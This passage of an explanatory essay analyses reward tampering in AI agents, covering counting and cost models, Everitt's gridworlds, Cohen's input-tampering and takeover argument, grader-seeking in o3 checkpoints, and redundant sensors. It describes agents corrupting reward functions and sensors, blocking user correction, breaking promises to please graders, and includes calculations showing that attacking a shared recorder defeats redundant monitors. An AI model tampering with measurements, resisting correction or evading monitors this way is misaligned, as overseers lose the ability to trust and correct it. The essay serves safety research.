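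This formula gives the same answer under every description, because dividing one repair into ten variants makes Ng ten times larger and wg ten times smaller. But someone who knows the total weight on each side can make the forecast without counting anything, and one participant in the discussion asks what counting still contributes.

Steven Byrnes replies that a suitable count can supply the weights. Suppose a 20-bit program is chosen at random, and a hack needs 10 particular bits while a repair needs 13. The hack leaves 10 bits free, so 1,024 programs contain it. The repair leaves 7 free, so 128 programs contain it. The hack is therefore eight times as likely, even though there is only one hack and one repair. Counting programs this way favours simplicity. It also explains why networks generalize, if simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. But the argument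 applies to an agent only if its search resembles drawing programs at random, which still has to be shown.

Research on automatic program repair provides an actual count to test this on. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studies two systems, SPR and Prophet, that generate small patches for a faulty program and accept those that pass its tests. The benchmark contained 69 real defects from eight open-source projects. For 45 of them, the search spaces contained no correct patch, and no search space contained more than four for any one defect. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. In the PHP project, which had about ten times as many tests as any other, they were only tens of times as common. All these patches change the program and not the tests, so the wrong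 ones are task-side shortcuts, but the same arithmetic applies.

A random draw from such a space would almost always produce a wrong patch. Three earlier systems whose search was no better than random each fixed one or two of the 69 defects, though partly because their search spaces contained few correct patches. SPR ranks candidates with hand-written rules, and Prophet with patterns learned from successful human patches. Their standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these with SPR and 15 with Prophet.

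Against 500 wrong patches, a single correct one has even odds only if the ranking gives it 500 times the weight of the average wrong patch. Prophet's results suggest that a learned ranking can come close to this, at least for small patches. However, when Long and Rinard enlarged the search spaces to include correct patches for more defects, the systems often found fewer correct patches, partly because they encountered more wrong ones first. This gives some support to the argument from scale.

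Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which a possibility deserves real weight if it could happen in many ways and there is no particular reason to think it won't. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would have given real weight to the possibility that neural networks memorize their training data. That is true, but it may have been sensible to believe this before anyone had trained such networks. A count is weak evidence that better information quickly outweighs. A developer who knows only that an agent has nine ways to tamper should take the possibility of tampering seriously, but would have better evidence after watching the agent repair a thousand programs in the same environment.

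### If the agent takes the best route

Number does matter by itself under one simple model. Give each route a net payoff, which is the value of the score it earns minus its cost to the agent. Suppose the payoffs are independent draws from a single continuous distribution, and the agent compares all the routes and takes the best. There are no ties, and nothing distinguishes the routes in advance, so each is equally likely to come out on top. Therefore

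P(best route is on the measurement side) = Nm / (Nm + Ng)

With nine tampering routes and one route through the goal, the probability of tampering is 90 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution. Patching is discouraging in this model because closing five of the nine routes only lowers the probability to 80 percent, and closing eight lowers it to 50.

More search makes no difference here, which is awkward for the argument from scale. An agent that examines three routes at random and takes the best of them still tampers 90 percent of the time, because the best of a random sample is equally likely to be any of the ten. Stronger search favours tampering only if the exploits are harder to find than the honest route, or pay better once found. The first is plausible, since the instructions describe the honest work and say nothing about the exploits. Suppose the agent knows the honest route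 from the start and discovers each of the nine others independently with probability q. If it discovers K of them, the best route is a tampering route with probability K/(K + 1). Averaging over K gives

P(tampering) = 1 − (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / (10q)

This is 4 percent when q is 0.01, 35 percent when q is 0.1 and 80 percent when q is 0.5. Better search then raises the figure, just as the argument from scale predicts, up to the limit of 90 percent set by the count.

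The assumption most likely to fail is that the routes' payoffs are independent. If all nine tampering routes need write access to the same folder and are otherwise equally good, they share one payoff, and the probability falls to 50 percent. If they form three groups of three, with one shared payoff per group, it is 75 percent. A list of exploits that are variations on one trick is therefore much less alarming than an equally long list of independent ones.

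The assumption of a single distribution may also fail. Suppose the honest route beats 95 percent of the tampering routes that could exist. It then beats nine random ones with probability 0.95⁹, or 63 percent, so the agent tampers 37 percent of the time. With 99 tampering routes, the agent tampers more than 99 percent of the time. Having many tampering routes can make tampering likely even when most of them are worse than the honest route, because only one has to be better. If the honest route beats every possible tampering route, the number of tampering routes makes no difference.

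The agent may also stop at the first route that is good enough instead of comparing them all. The order of search then determines which route it takes, and the forecast again depends on the weights.

### If the agent takes the cheapest route

When a repair and a deletion both bring the score to 100 percent, they differ only in cost. Suppose the costs are independent and follow exponential distributions, in which low costs are the most common and high ones become steadily rarer. Tampering routes have rate a, so that their mean cost is 1/a, and goal routes have rate b. The chance that one tampering route costs more than t is e^(−at), so the chance that all of them do is e^(−Nm·a·t). The cheapest tampering route therefore also has an exponential cost, with rate Nm·a, and the cheapest goal route has one with rate Ng·b. When two such costs compete, the chance that the first is lower is its share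 of the combined rate:

P(cheapest route is on the measurement side) = Nm·a / (Nm·a + Ng·b)

With nine tampering routes that take a mean effort of 50 each and one goal route that takes a mean effort of 5, a is 0.02, b is 0.2, and the probability of tampering is 0.18/0.38, or 47 percent. A typical tampering route takes ten times as much effort as the goal route, but the easiest of the nine takes only 50/9, or about 5.6, on average. If the task becomes ten times harder and tampering doesn't, b falls to 0.02 and the probability rises to 90 percent, with the same routes available.

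| Tampering routes (mean cost 50) | Repair has mean cost 5 | Repair has mean cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 50% |
| Nine | 47% | 90% |
| Ninety | 90% | 99% |
| Nine, with 40 added to the cost of each | 0.02% | 40% |

In the first three rows, multiplying the number of tampering routes by ten changes the odds as much as multiplying the cost of the repair by ten, and the same holds for any other factor. This is because the exponential distribution always leaves some chance that a route costs almost nothing, and each added route makes it more likely that at least one does.

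In the last row, every tampering route has a minimum cost, so none can have a very low cost by chance. Suppose a monitor catches half of all tampering, and the agent treats being caught as a loss of 80 units. The expected penalty adds 40 to the cost of every tampering route, however many there are. A repair with a mean cost of 5 costs more than 40 with probability e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 percent, so even a million tampering routes could not raise the probability of tampering above that. For the harder task, the ceiling is e^(−0.8), or 45 percent, whereas closing five of the nine routes would only have lowered the probability from 90 percent to 80. An agent that refuses to tamper however much the repair costs is the extreme case of such a floor.

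The comparison between the two columns assumes that tampering stays equally difficult as the task gets harder. Thaman kept the available exploits the same while making the honest work harder, as did Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, and both generally saw more hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports less hacking on larger datasets, where an honest pattern is easier to fit. Outside such experiments, a developer might guard the measurements on a difficult and valuable task more carefully, so tampering would become harder along with the honest work.

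The model also assumes that every route works. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as honest runs, but none earned any reward. Even if the agent can keep trying, an exploit that uses a tenth as many tokens as an honest run and succeeds one time in twenty uses twice as many tokens per success.

Capability may also change what an agent gains from each kind of effort. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent starts putting effort into making its output harder to evaluate, because further honest work brings diminishing returns. They give a partial analysis but no proof. They define the threshold as the point where the marginal return on honest work equals the marginal return on degrading the evaluation, and this definition does not include the number of ways to degrade it.

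### Cost in the economics of gaming

Research on strategic classification studies people who change their behaviour to do better under a scoring rule. Some of these changes are gaming and some are real improvement, and in this literature the balance depends on how much effort each takes. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only features, such as test and homework scores, that rise with effort at a diminishing or constant rate. The evaluator may use any monotone rule, meaning that higher features never lower the result and some feature can always be raised to increase it.

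Their central result depends on how efficiently other actions can substitute for the desired one. Let κ be the smallest amount of effort, spent on any mix of actions, that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of effort on the desired action. κ can't exceed 1, because the mix can be the desired action alone. If κ is less than 1, no monotone rule will get the agent to put any effort into the desired action. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will get the agent to spend its whole effort budget on that action.

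In their classroom example, an hour of studying adds 2 units of input to both the test score and the homework score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework score alone. Cheating raises either score more efficiently, and there are two ways to cheat and only one way to study. But matching the effect of one hour of study on both scores takes 2/3 of an hour of each kind of cheating, or 4/3 hours in total, so a teacher who balances the two scores properly can make studying the best choice.

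A hundred more ways to cheat in the test at the same rate of 3 would change nothing, since none of them would reduce the time needed to replace an hour of study. But if a single new trick raised both scores by 2.1 per hour, replacing an hour of study would take 2/2.1, or about 0.95 hours, and no monotone grading rule could induce any studying. More routes make it more likely that such a trick exists, which is also why the number of routes mattered in the cost model.

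The result assumes that the student optimizes perfectly and that the teacher knows how effort turns into scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to more general costs and to agents who do not fully know the causal graph or the rule.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) model gaming and improvement with a causal graph. Both are interventions on features, but improvement raises the true quantity on average and gaming does not. Miller et al. prove that finding a rule that induces improvement is at least as hard as working out which way the graph's arrows point. Suppose we know which variables are linked but not in which direction, the variables are bounded, and for every arrow some intervention on the cause raises the expected value of the effect. Then a method that always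 finds an improvement-inducing rule when one exists, and otherwise reports failure, could determine every direction with one use per link. For each link, we would posit an agent that can freely change one of the two variables and nothing else, and use the method to look for a rule that improves the other. The method succeeds only if the arrow points from the variable the agent can change to the other one.

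Knowing the arrows is still not enough to predict what agents do. Miller and colleagues give an example with the chain X → Y → Z, in which Y is the true quantity and the rule rewards Z alone. In a hiring process, X could be practice, Y engineering skill and Z the contributions on a candidate's public profile. Z does not affect Y, so the rule seems to invite pure gaming. Let the agent change X by x and Z by z, gain z from the rule and pay

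0.625x² + 0.625z² − 0.75xz

The last term makes it easier to raise both together, perhaps because contributions take less work to write after practice. The agent does best to raise Z by 1.25 and X by 0.75, so skill also rises by 0.75. With the opposite sign on the last term, the agent still raises Z by 1.25 but lowers X by 0.75, so skill falls by 0.75. The graph and the rule are the same in both cases.

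## Reward-learning theory: when an agent has reason to use the measurement side

The cost models assume that an agent gains something by tampering. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward, examine when that assumption holds. They ask whether the agent's actions can affect the reward through the measuring channel, and whether the agent's design or training gives it a reason to pursue reward obtained that way, but they do not count routes.

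### Reading an incentive off a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues describe several ways an agent can corrupt its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also tamper with the feedback that people use to train or correct the reward function. A robot that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The 2021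 version of the paper classifies feedback tampering as a type of reward-function tampering, because both change the function.

To work out when an agent would do such things, the paper uses causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with two extra kinds of node: square ones for the agent's decisions and diamond-shaped ones for the utility it maximizes. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. In simplified form, the intended route and the three kinds of tampering look like this:

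- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → user's feedback → reward function → reward
- action → sensor → observation → reward

Under the test in *Agent Incentives*, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable only if a path runs from the agent's decision through the variable to the reward. If every path from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that uses a camera only to steer has a reason to clean the lens but not to tape a picture over it.

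Such a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the path through it still exists, but the agent gains nothing by following it.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can change

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a simple simulated world of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

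d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are d = +1 and r = −1. They start reversed, at d = −1 and r = +1. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. But d and r also have their own tiles, and whenever the agent steps on one, it flips that setting's sign.

Suppose the world contains one diamond and two rocks. The agent can earn at most 1 per step under the intended settings and 2 under the faulty ones. If it avoids the user and steps once on the tile for d, both settings are +1 and it can earn 3. An optimal standard agent does this and then collects the diamond and both rocks.

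Current-reward-function optimization, an idea that the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes the incentive to inflate the settings. A standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time. The modified agent scores all future states with the function in force now:

- standard agent: sum over future times t of R(state at t; function at t)
- current-function agent, deciding at time k: sum over future times t of R(state at t; function at k)

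Stepping on a tile would still change the reward that the program computes later, so the causal path from the agent's action through the reward function to the recorded reward is intact. But the agent now judges the plan "switch d, then collect everything" by the present settings, which give two points for the rocks and take one away for the diamond. The plan therefore earns 1 per step, against 2 for collecting only the rocks, so the agent has no reason to use that path.

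What the agent does instead depends on how it treats its own future decisions. One version predicts that a changed reward function would lead it to act differently later, so it protects its current function by avoiding both the user and the tiles, and it collects rocks. This agent no longer inflates its reward, but it still prevents the user from correcting it, which Everitt and colleagues also count as reward tampering. Another version plans as if its current function would govern all its later choices. It has no reason to seek or avoid a change, so it passes the user on its way, receives the correction and collects diamonds. A further design treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it.

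| Design | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | Preserves the faulty settings | Rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction | Diamonds |
| Learning the intended function | Goes to the user for the correction | Diamonds |

All four agents move on the same grid with the same tiles, so a count of what each could do would be the same.

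The results for the current-function designs hold only if nothing else in the world responds directly to the reward function. If other parties can inspect it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design that learns the intended function may give the agent an incentive to get information by undesirable means, and the paper mentions forceful interrogation of the user.

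Fixing the reward function also does not protect its input. In another version of the gridworld, the reward depends on the diamonds visible in the goal area, and the agent can see only four tiles. By visiting a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a picture to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four visible tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues prefer a remedy from Bill Hibbard, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can know that the picture is not a diamond. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

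Tampering with the input also hurts the agent's planning when the agent and the reward function share a camera, because the agent needs accurate observations to plan well. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can corrupt that one and keep its own observations accurate. A developer who adds a separate sensor for scoring may therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper.

### The message and what it is about

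Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealized agent that must learn its goal from its observations. A reward is a message that the developer intends to report on something in the world, its referent, but the agent receives only the message.

Michael Cohen explains the problem with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly represents how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, while under the proximal model it is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two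 numbers are the same and every observation fits both models.

The agent could test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would follow the paper, which refutes the distal model. No test can refute every proximal model in the same way, because the reward is by construction whatever arrives through the channel. If the developers press a button to mark such rewards as false, the agent can adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera records unless somebody presses the button. Cohen suggests developers might be able to make proximal models so complicated that the agent never considers them, but leaves open whether this would work.

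The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that separate the two models are possible and cheap.
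5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the experiment and discovers that it can earn reward by controlling what the camera sees. The argument that it could keep this control also needs the other two. Under the fifth, some way to secure the reward probably exists, and under the sixth, people would probably fail to stop the agent from using it. In Cohen's view, the best way to secure the reward would be to take over the world, since even a small remaining chance of interference is worth removing.

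A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of p. Trying the paper costs at most one step's reward, or 0.6. If the proximal model is right, a sheet that reads "1" then earns an extra 0.4 on each remaining step. The experiment is worthwhile on average if

p × 0.4 × (remaining steps) > 0.6

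or if the number of remaining steps exceeds 1.5/p. With p at 1 percent, 150 steps are enough. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would need p to be above 30 percent, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or planning only a short way ahead, as a possible safeguard. If p is one in a billion, the agent needs a horizon of more than 1.5 billion steps.

Cohen thinks p would be very low for an agent that has only ever played chess. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler model than one with a planet, a computer and a simulated chess game, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which is right. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Other assumptions can fail too. An agent that no longer learns from its observations can't benefit from the experiment, and physically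 isolating an agent together with its human operator might defeat the fifth assumption. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept such limits without a good reason. If at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents and do not try to avoid the assumptions, Cohen gives a 10 percent chance that at least one assumption fails for every such agent, and calls this estimate optimistic. The estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't follow from the theory.

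The essay also criticizes current-reward-function optimization. Cohen thinks tampering with a known reward function is not a real problem for an agent that plans with a model of the world, because such an agent does not need to represent the function as something that could change. The remaining problem is tampering with the input, and Cohen argues that Everitt and colleagues' solution requires an accurate model of the environment that nobody can write for the real world.

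The magic box allows more than one proximal model. The reward could be the number in the camera's view, the output of the software, the signal in a wire or the value in a memory cell. Dividing the channel more finely adds more models, just as it added nodes to the causal graphs. But the argument needs only one proximal model that the agent takes seriously enough to test.

### Feedback as an object in the world

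Most simulators used in reinforcement learning deliver the reward through a separate channel that the agent cannot tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without such a channel. All feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in the simulated world. The main type of register is a pair of blocks, and it stores a value as the distance between them along one axis. An agent whose task is to collect apples can also change that value by pushing the blocks.

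Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the program records a reward of 1 by placing the second block at position 1. If the agent pushes the second block to 5, it reads a reward of 5, but only until the program next writes to the register. If it instead pushes the base block to −4 once, every later reading is 4 too high, because the program continues to place the second block relative to the base block's original position.

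Kumar and colleagues also give a formal version, the corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action and may send the supervisor a query, such as a question about a hypothetical action. The supervisor's true answer passes through a corruption function that depends on the state of the world, and the agent learns only from the output. The evaluation uses the true reward, which the agent cannot influence, so developers can compare the agent's apparent performance with its actual performance. They describe the platform's design and leave extensive experiments to later work, so their report provides a way to test for tampering incentives but no evidence of how common they are.

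For an agent that maximizes the reward it observes, the condition for tampering is

value of the best open measurement-side route > value of the best goal route

where the value includes the cost of the route and the risk that someone stops the agent. A majority of routes on the measurement side is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the gridworld, one step on one tile was enough. In REALab, a thousand more ways to reach the apples would not protect the base block unless one of them earned more than pushing it. Extra measurement-side routes matter because they make it more likely that at least one is open and worthwhile, as in the cost models. A developer can also leave every route open and make the whole group worthless, which is what current-reward-function optimization does to changes in the reward function.

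### Whether trained systems seek reward

This condition applies to an agent that chooses actions for the reward they will bring. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, the optimization target of a trained system. Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. In these methods, reward determines how training changes the network, but the network need not represent reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself. It may have a reason not to, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead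 of tidying up.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, the object and red things.

If Turner is right, an agent may not use a measurement-side route even when it is available, easy to use and highly rewarded. The exception is a route that the agent happens to take during training. A robot that presses the button by chance early on will become more likely to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects. More buttons within reach would make such an accident more likely, so the number of routes matters somewhat even for a system that does not seek reward.

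Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns reward if it is to do well. Having learned this strategy, it would probably consider using it elsewhere. Turner's side answered that humans start a new game with expectations about what counts as success and then refine them, but Cohen considers this the same strategy described in different words. Cohen's reply is persuasive for tasks in which the agent has to discover the scoring rule. It is weaker for a coding agent whose instructions describe the work, since that agent can often score well by following them. Cohen also attributes Turner's objection to a belief that human brains learn only by reinforcement, but Turner's point about how training updates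 a network doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

Part of the disagreement is about which algorithms matter. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Cohen and colleagues analyse agents that clearly optimize reward, because they predict the reward of each plan and pick the plan with the highest prediction.

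Turner originally thought that a system early in reinforcement learning would have learned nothing about reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner has since accepted that language models have already been trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

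Other researchers treat reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that pursuing reward, following a mixture of context-dependent habits, and pursuing an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all lead to behaviour that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends, but finds that the same is true of several related motives. Training scores alone cannot show which motive a system has, since a system that wants the task done and one that wants the reward can behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

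### Tests on language models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of programs that use the first style, the measure is the gap

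R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers avoid stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or realize it is being tested.

The opposing preferences were necessary. When the documents in preliminary experiments described only one authority's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified the favoured authority of three such models on short Python tasks.

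Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, while the results of comparisons between other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards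 the grader from 33 to 86 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model care what its grader rewards, at least in coding tasks and without safety training. It does not fully answer Turner, because the test cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose. This matters less for predicting tampering, since either motive could lead a model to use a measurement-side route. But changing coding style or breaking a promise to satisfy a grader does not involve tampering with the grader itself.

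Cheating by a finished model is weaker evidence of reward-seeking. As *confusion around the term reward hacking* notes, training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it game tasks, even though it never earned reward for doing so. The post also mentions speculation that well-designed rewards can teach a model persistence, which then leads it to game tasks it can't otherwise complete.

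## Redundant measurements: when tampering must succeed several times

In the models so far, one successful exploit was enough to raise the number. A developer can change this by measuring the same outcome in several ways and rewarding the agent only when every measurement indicates success. An agent that wants to fake the outcome then has to make every instrument give a false reading at once, and if it succeeds with only some of them, the conflicting readings may reveal the tampering. Anyone who predicts tampering from the number of causes should instead expect more of it, because each added instrument is another cause of the reward.

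### Why honest readings agree

This idea grew out of work on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described in a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera, and a model predicts what the camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. If the plan lets a thief take the diamond and hang a photograph of it in front of the lens, the model has to account for the photograph to predict the footage correctly, so it probably contains the information that the diamond is gone. That information is hard to extract because people who train the model to answer "is the diamond still there?" can only grade its answers by the footage. A model that answers according to what the footage looks like would therefore get a perfect score.

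The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes comparing explanations instead. Researchers would first study cases in which nobody had tampered with the camera, to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond. In all of these cases, the footage shows a diamond because the diamond is there. Given a new plan, the researchers would test whether the same reason explains the footage. If it doesn't, the diamond appears on screen for some other reason, which is grounds for suspicion even if nobody can identify that reason. ARC described this as a vague hope and left most of the difficulties for later.

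Roger and colleagues argue that the task gets easier with several measurements. When three instruments all report a diamond and nobody has interfered, they agree because the diamond is their common cause. A thief who takes the diamond removes that cause and has to make the instruments agree some other way. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary robot that understands only how the predictive model works in ordinary cases. The robot follows the model's calculation of the first reading and then has to guess the others. If the diamond is there, the robot recognizes the step where the model normally works out whether there is a diamond, and guesses that the other readings will also be positive. If a trick produced the first reading, the calculation looks unfamiliar and the robot cannot tell what the other instruments will show.

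Failed tampering may also leave evidence. If two cameras watch the vault and an agent hacks only one, the recordings will contradict each other. Honest work that goes wrong doesn't usually have this effect, because a badly guarded diamond disappears from both recordings. Conflicting readings therefore suggest tampering. A single yes-or-no reading cannot conflict with itself, but a single video can reveal tampering because its many details have to fit together. As in the model by Suhr and colleagues, extra instruments help because they give the goal more visible effects.

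Roger and colleagues point out several gaps in the argument. Some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. If outsiders also tamper, the same evidence can appear when the AI system has protected the diamond from them. It is also unclear whether a model that predicts measurements computes "is the diamond there?" in the same way for easy and hard cases, as the robot story requires.

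### Three sensors and a shared recorder

A small calculation shows how much redundancy can help. Suppose the agent has not achieved the goal, and three sensors will correctly report failure unless the agent tampers with them. There are four ways to tamper with each sensor, so the agent can choose among 4³ = 64 combinations, compared with four if there were only one sensor. The agent makes one attempt on each sensor, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Then

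- all three attempts succeed with probability 0.2³ = 0.008
- all three fail with probability 0.8³ = 0.512
- the readings conflict with probability 1 − 0.008 − 0.512 = 0.48

Going from one sensor to three multiplies the number of combinations by 16 but divides the chance that tampering succeeds by 25. The agent is 60 times as likely to produce conflicting readings as to succeed. Counting combinations is misleading because it counts possible attempts, most of which fail.

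Now suppose all three sensors send their readings to one recorder, and the agent has a 0.2 chance of making the recorder write down three positive readings whatever the sensors send. An agent that attacks both the recorder and the sensors succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.008) = 0.2064

Adding the recorder as a cause, with one way to alter it, makes success about 26 times as likely. If the agent attacks only the recorder, it succeeds with probability 0.2, and if it fails, the readings still agree because all three sensors report failure. Attacking the sensors as well adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success and creates a 38 percent chance of conflicting readings. An agent that wanted to avoid suspicion would therefore ignore all 64 combinations of attacks on the sensors.

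| Sensors | Success, separate records | Conflicting readings, separate records | Success, shared recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.48 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.89 | 0.200 |

With a shared recorder, adding sensors cannot lower the agent's chance of success below 0.2. A fourth sensor would lower it only from 0.206 to 0.201. If the developer instead secured the recorder so that an attack on it worked one time in a hundred, the chance would fall to 0.018. Bottlenecks, the parts that every reading passes through, therefore matter more than the number of causes.

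They also affect which route is more likely to produce reward. Suppose honest work on a difficult task succeeds one time in ten. With three separate sensors, an agent that maximizes its chance of reward will work honestly, because tampering succeeds with a probability of only 0.008. With the shared recorder, it will tamper, because tampering then succeeds with a probability of 0.2. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a similar danger. If tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers who select plans by their predicted results may end up with powerful systems that corrupt the measurements.

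A bottleneck also gives a developer less reason to trust a good result. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs achieve the goal honestly and the other 50 attempt to fake it. Among runs with three positive readings, less than 1 percent are fakes if the three sensors are separate, compared with about 17 percent if they share the recorder.

The coding example has a bottleneck of this kind. One runner executes all ten tests and one script calculates the score, so an agent that controls the runner needs to succeed only once, even though the ten tests look like ten measurements.

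Sensors can also share a weakness without sharing a recorder. If three identical cameras have the same flaw, one exploit may work on all of them or on none, and the chance of success is back at 0.2 with no risk of conflicting readings. Retries weaken the protection too. If the agent can try all four methods on every sensor, each with an independent 0.2 chance of success, and nobody reacts to the failures, it defeats each sensor with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 and all three with probability 0.21. With ten methods per sensor, the chance of defeating all three rises to 0.71. The number of ways to tamper therefore matters again, but only if failures have no consequences.

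Redundancy works best against an agent that is bad at tampering. If practice raises the success rate of a single attempt from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent fools all three sensors 73 percent of the time and produces conflicting readings only 27 percent of the time. Training makes redundancy less effective because it rewards runs in which every reading is positive, which removes the failed attempts that would have exposed the agent. Roger and colleagues expect evidence of failed tampering to become scarce for this reason. They suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering themselves, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper carelessly in a safe environment.

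### Four datasets in which the truth is known

To test whether a model's internal workings reveal tampering, Roger and colleagues built four datasets. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a label that records what really happened. The trusted set contains easier cases, and its measurements are always right. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and includes fake positives. This split imitates the situation of a developer who understands an AI system's behaviour while it copies human demonstrations, but can no longer follow it after reinforcement learning. A detector has to tell real positives from fake ones in the untrusted set without having seen any of that set's true labels.

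The texts in the diamond dataset are short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each carry out a few actions. Three measurements then check whether the greatest shine in the vault matches a diamond's, whether the greatest hardness does, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has already rewritten the functions that report shine and contents, so a separate trick fools each measurement. However, the vault is a bottleneck, like the recorder, because all three measurements query it and some actions replace it with a fake that resembles a vault with a diamond in it.

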